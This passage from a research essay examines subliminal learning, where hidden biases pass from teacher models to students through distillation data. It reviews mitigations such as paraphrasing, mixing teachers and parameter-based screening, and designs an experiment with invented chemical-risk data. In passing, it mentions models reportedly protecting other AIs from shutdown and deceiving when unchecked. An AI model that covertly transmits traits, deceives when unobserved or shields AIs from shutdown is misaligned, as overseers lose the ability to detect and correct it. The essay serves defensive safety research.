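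This effect is much larger than most of those seen between dissimilar models with number lists, and it weakens the case for relying on a fresh initialization when the data are prose. But Prasanna and colleagues point out that the student may only have become more likely to mention the animal, without preferring it. In their other experiments, more complicated hidden behaviours passed much more weakly to a student with a different base model.

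Filtering is still worthwhile against traits that are visible in individual outputs, since ten censored answers about Taiwan were enough to change a student model. It works less well against a bias that appears only across many outputs. For example, when a teacher model labels too few chemical leaks as serious, each wrong label may look defensible to a reader.

Some researchers therefore examine the dataset as a whole. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Hu et al., 2026) reports recovering a teacher's hidden trait from its data by prompt optimization, an automated search for a suitable prompt. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* found that the parameter changes from training on a steered teacher's data correlate with the teacher's steering vector. This is promising for audits, but a frontier model's traits come from its training, not from a vector that an auditor already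 has.

### Paraphrasing

If a trait passes through the teacher's choice of words, rewriting the text might remove it. Prasanna and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues reduced transfer through number lists by paraphrasing the prompts. Prasanna's group tried this and two stronger versions on their own data, using the student model to do the rewriting.

| Text that the student model paraphrased | Student names the animal | Mathematics accuracy |
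|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 77% |
| Prompts only | 22% | 78% |
| Answers, a passage at a time | 11% | 73% |
| Answers, all at once | 5% | 53% |

Paraphrasing the prompts did not reduce mathematical skill, but it left most of the preference in place. Paraphrasing whole answers removed nearly all of the preference, along with much of the mathematical skill, partly because the paraphrases were often much shorter than the originals. The results also vary between models. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrased prompts on students that shared their teacher's base model, and many of the students still acquired the trait.

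The choice of paraphraser also matters, because a paraphraser can pass on its own preference, as Gisler and colleagues' teacher did. A project that used one frontier model to clean another's text could replace the original model's traits with the paraphraser's. A Predictor only returns probabilities and so could not paraphrase the text itself. The project would need a separate language model that it trusted.

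### Mixing several teachers

Schrodi and colleagues also found that mixing data from teachers with different biases inhibits hidden transfer, again according to Prasanna and colleagues. How far this would help a Predictor depends on how different the teachers' biases are. Suppose each teacher's bias on some question varies around zero with standard deviation σ, and any two teachers' biases have correlation ρ. The average bias of k teachers then has standard deviation

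σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If a trait varies between teachers with standard deviation σ, averaging over four unrelated teachers reduces the standard deviation to 0.5σ. If the teachers' traits have a correlation of 0.5, averaging over four reduces it only to 0.79σ, and adding more teachers cannot bring it below 0.71σ. Averaging would not remove a tendency that all frontier models share, such as the reported tendency to protect other AIs from shutdown.

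Prasanna and colleagues doubt that a developer would have several equally capable teachers with unrelated biases. They instead replaced up to 20 per cent of the teacher's data with answers from the unbiased student model. This weakened the preference but also reduced the gain in mathematics, and the trade-off between the two did not improve.

### Accepting only checked answers

A developer could discard any teacher's answer that a computation, proof or measurement does not confirm. Yanagisawa and colleagues tested a simple form of this on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. They removed solutions that had a wrong final answer or mentioned the teacher's favourite animal. When Gemma-3-4B was trained on the remaining solutions, its probability of naming the animal still rose by an average of 13.3 percentage points (95 per cent interval about ±6 points). It did not rise in students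 of an unbiased teacher. In the four other models tested, the average rise was about one point or less. Each student had the same base model as its teacher.

Checked technical answers may be fairly safe when the teacher and student are different models. Prasanna and colleagues added everyday requests to their data because the mathematics alone passed on little of the preference. They suggest that mathematical answers leave the teacher less freedom in what to write.

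A check on the final answer does not constrain the reasoning that leads to it. It is safer to store only the part that was checked, such as the number a program returned or the theorem a proof checker accepted. None of the teacher's wording would then enter the data. Such results already count as facts under the contextualization rule of Bengio and colleagues.

The teacher could still influence the student by choosing the questions. Suppose 30 per cent of a group of compounds are toxic, and a teacher picks 100 of them for laboratory tests. If it tends to pick familiar, harmless ones, perhaps only 10 will be toxic. Every test result is accurate, but a student that treats the tested compounds as typical will estimate a 10 per cent chance that a new one is toxic. The developer can prevent this by choosing the compounds at random. A harder problem is that nobody can check most of the claims a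 guardrail needs help with.

### Passing on less of the teacher

Hard labels pass on less of the teacher than soft labels do, but a compromise between the two may pass on more than either. When Tang and colleagues gave students only the teacher's most likely next tokens, a preference for bears passed on most strongly with 5 to 30 tokens, and less strongly with all of them. Rounding the teacher's probabilities can remove detail that a guardrail needs. For example, a 1.2 per cent risk of serious harm becomes zero when rounded to the nearest 10 per cent, so a guardrail with a 1 per cent limit would miss it.

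A developer can also penalize the student for departing from the original model's predictions. Yanagisawa and colleagues did this, applying the heaviest penalty at the start of training. In the mathematics experiments, the penalty cut the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.3 to 0.9 points, and the students kept nearly all their gain in accuracy. However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found that explicit penalties can produce strong transfer where ordinary full fine-tuning typically produces none. Differences in the type, strength and timing of the penalties may explain the conflicting results. A new Predictor would have no original model to stay close to, unless its builders first trained a version on human data.

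Prasanna and colleagues got one of their best results by training on 1,000 answers 16 times instead of on 16,000 answers once, which reduced the preference from 34 to 2 per cent without harming mathematics. Repetition may not block transfer through soft labels, since Tang and colleagues got nearly full transfer from a few hundred reused texts. Repeating a small set of examples also suits a narrow skill better than the broad knowledge that a Predictor needs.

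The other successful method, inoculation prompting, is relevant to contextualization. The student trains under an instruction to show the unwanted trait, such as "You love owls", and the developer removes the instruction afterwards, hoping the student will attribute the trait to the instruction and behave normally without it. This worked well when the instruction named the trait precisely but poorly when the instruction was vague. A label that gives only the source, such as "model M wrote this", resembles the vague instructions, so it might not confine a trait to text with that label. However, these students were ordinary language models, whereas a Bayesian student would also be trained to infer why M wrote the text.

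### Why testing the teacher is not enough

Tang and colleagues found that the strength of a teacher's measured trait does not determine how much of the trait it passes on. A developer therefore can't reliably limit inheritance by testing several possible teachers and using the one with the weakest trait.

They again used synthetic documents to give Pythia-160M teachers a preference for bears, but changed where and how the documents mentioned bears. They trained five teachers on each kind of document, and each teacher supplied soft labels to two students. All the teachers trained for the same number of steps.

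Teachers whose documents discussed bears at the start preferred bears about as strongly as teachers whose documents discussed them at the end, but passed far less of the preference to their students. With about 2,000 documents instead of 8,000, the first group had the stronger preference and still passed on less of it. First-person documents ("I've always found bears deeply endearing") produced more biased teachers than third-person documents, but less transfer.

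Deleting the sentences about bears from more of the documents steadily reduced transfer, but the teachers' own preference changed little until fewer than a quarter of the documents still contained those sentences. The researchers suggest that how a preference is written affects the teacher's next-token probabilities in ways that questions about favourite animals don't measure. They used one animal and one small model, and treat the results as a sign of sensitivity rather than general rules.

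To predict what a teacher will pass on, a developer would therefore need to study its training data as well as its answers, but companies seldom release that data for frontier models. Testing can still rule out an obviously bad teacher, but a low score doesn't put a limit on what the student will acquire.

The tests also require somebody to know which trait to look for. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a method that avoids this requirement. They have one teacher generate datasets for several different tasks, then fine-tune a separate copy of the teacher's base model on each dataset. A hidden trait should change every copy's parameters in much the same way, while the changes from learning the tasks should differ between copies. The method averages the parameter changes across the copies and divides that average, in each direction,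 by how much the copies vary in that direction.

Suppose three copies move by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait's direction and by 1, 5 and 9 along a skill's direction. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, and the variances are 0.02 and 10.7. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.5 for the skill. Amplifying the resulting direction in the model makes the trait easy to recognize.

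On Qwen2.5-7B, the method recovered animal preferences without information about which animal to look for. Egan and colleagues call it a screening procedure because it always returns some direction, whether or not that direction corresponds to a trait. It also requires students that share the teacher's base model, so the Predictor's builders could not apply it directly to a newly initialized student. A company could still use it to screen its own model before providing it as a teacher.

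### An experiment on a Bayesian student

None of these tests involved a Bayesian student. A direct experiment would train pairs of small Predictors that differ only in their teacher. The two in each pair would share the same architecture, random starting weights, order of data and records of a simulated world, such as a factory that handles invented chemicals. Because the experimenters wrote the simulation, they would know the true risk of every accident in it.

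The two teachers would come from one base model. One would train on documents that mention in passing that chemical leaks rarely hurt anyone. The other, the placebo teacher, would train on similar documents without that claim. Given Tang and colleagues' results, the experimenters should make several pairs of teachers from documents written in different ways.

In separate runs, the teacher would write records, label them as facts or claims, propose explanations, or estimate probabilities. Where the task allowed, the experimenters would also vary whether the student received text, a single label, one probability or the teacher's full token probabilities. Each run would have two versions, one with teacher outputs about leaks to measure visible inheritance, and one with filtered outputs on unrelated subjects to measure hidden transfer.

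Two more students would make the results easier to interpret. One would be a copy of the teacher's base model, trained on the same outputs. If even this student did not acquire the belief, the Predictor's failure to acquire it would mean little. The other would be an ordinary language model with random starting weights. Comparing it with the Predictor would help show how much protection comes from the random starting weights and how much, if any, comes from Bayesian training.

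The experimenters would then ask each Predictor for the probability of statements in two wordings, factual ("A leak of this compound injures somebody") and reported ("Model M wrote that a leak of this compound injures nobody"). They would include the negation of each statement, to distinguish a changed belief from familiarity with a word, and statements about other harms, to see whether the slant spreads. Log-odds are the right scale for comparing the answers, because a fall from 1.2 to 0.8 per cent matters far more for a guardrail than a fall from 50 to 49.6 per cent, and is about 25 times as large on that scale.

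For the runs on unrelated subjects, the difference between the two Predictors in a pair would have these meanings.

| Reported wording | Factual wording | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Differs | Same | The student learned about the teacher's belief without adopting it |
| Differs | Differs | The student learned about the belief, and its own estimates shifted too |
| Same | Differs | The belief passed to the student without the student attributing it to the teacher |
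| Same | Same | No detectable transfer, provided that the copy of the teacher's base model acquired the belief |

When the teacher writes about leaks, a difference in factual wording isn't necessarily a fault, because a Bayesian student should give some weight to what the teacher says. The test is whether the student gives it the right weight. If the teacher only answers yes or no, the experimenters can measure the teacher's error rates, use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct estimate, and compare it with the student's.

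Comparing the Predictor with the ordinary language model would help decide between the four views. If neither model's estimates shifted, a fresh initialization would be enough protection in this setting. If only the ordinary model's estimates shifted, the protection would come from the Bayesian training. If both shifted, the builders would have reason to exclude frontier models, or to use them only in the jobs and formats that showed no effect.

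### How many seeds a small effect needs

A student's answers also depend on its random seed, which fixes its starting weights and the order of its data. If answers vary between seeds with standard deviation s, then to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of size d, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = 15.7 (s/d)²

students. A shift of 0.2 in log-odds would take a 1.2 per cent risk to just under 1 per cent, enough to get a harmful action past a guardrail with a 1 per cent limit. If s is 0.4, detecting it takes 63 students per group. With three seeds, the number Yanagisawa and colleagues used for each configuration, the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.9 or more, which would take 1.2 per cent to about 0.5.

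Giving both students in a pair the same seed makes the comparison more precise. If their answers then have a correlation of 0.8, about 13 pairs are enough. Detecting a shift half as large would still take about 50 pairs.

Teachers vary in what they transmit, so testing several teachers gives stronger evidence than testing the same number of students from one. If the standard deviation between teachers is 0.2, testing 100 students of one teacher gives a standard error of 0.20, while testing ten students from each of ten teachers gives 0.07. Experimenters should also choose their main comparison in advance, since 40 comparisons at the 5% significance level would produce about two false alarms by chance. They should test at several points in training, because Yanagisawa and colleagues saw traits appear and then fade before training ended.

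### What the experiment would miss

Training dozens of students is affordable only if they are small, and a full-sized Predictor might acquire traits more or less readily than they do. The implanted belief would come from a few thousand documents, whereas a frontier model's tendencies come from a vast amount of human writing and from human feedback. Tang and colleagues found that changing only the style of the documents changed how much their teachers passed on, so natural traits might pass quite differently from implanted ones. A trait that appears only in certain situations, such as deceiving when nobody is checking, could pass to the student without affecting its answers to any of the test questions.

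The experiment would also miss any trait that the experimenters did not implant. Both teachers would inherit the same tendencies from their base model, and a tendency that passed equally to both students would not show up as a difference between them. To look for such traits, the experimenters could add students that learned only from the simulation and human data. But the students with teachers would also have learned ordinary knowledge from them, so it would be hard to tell which differences were inherited traits.
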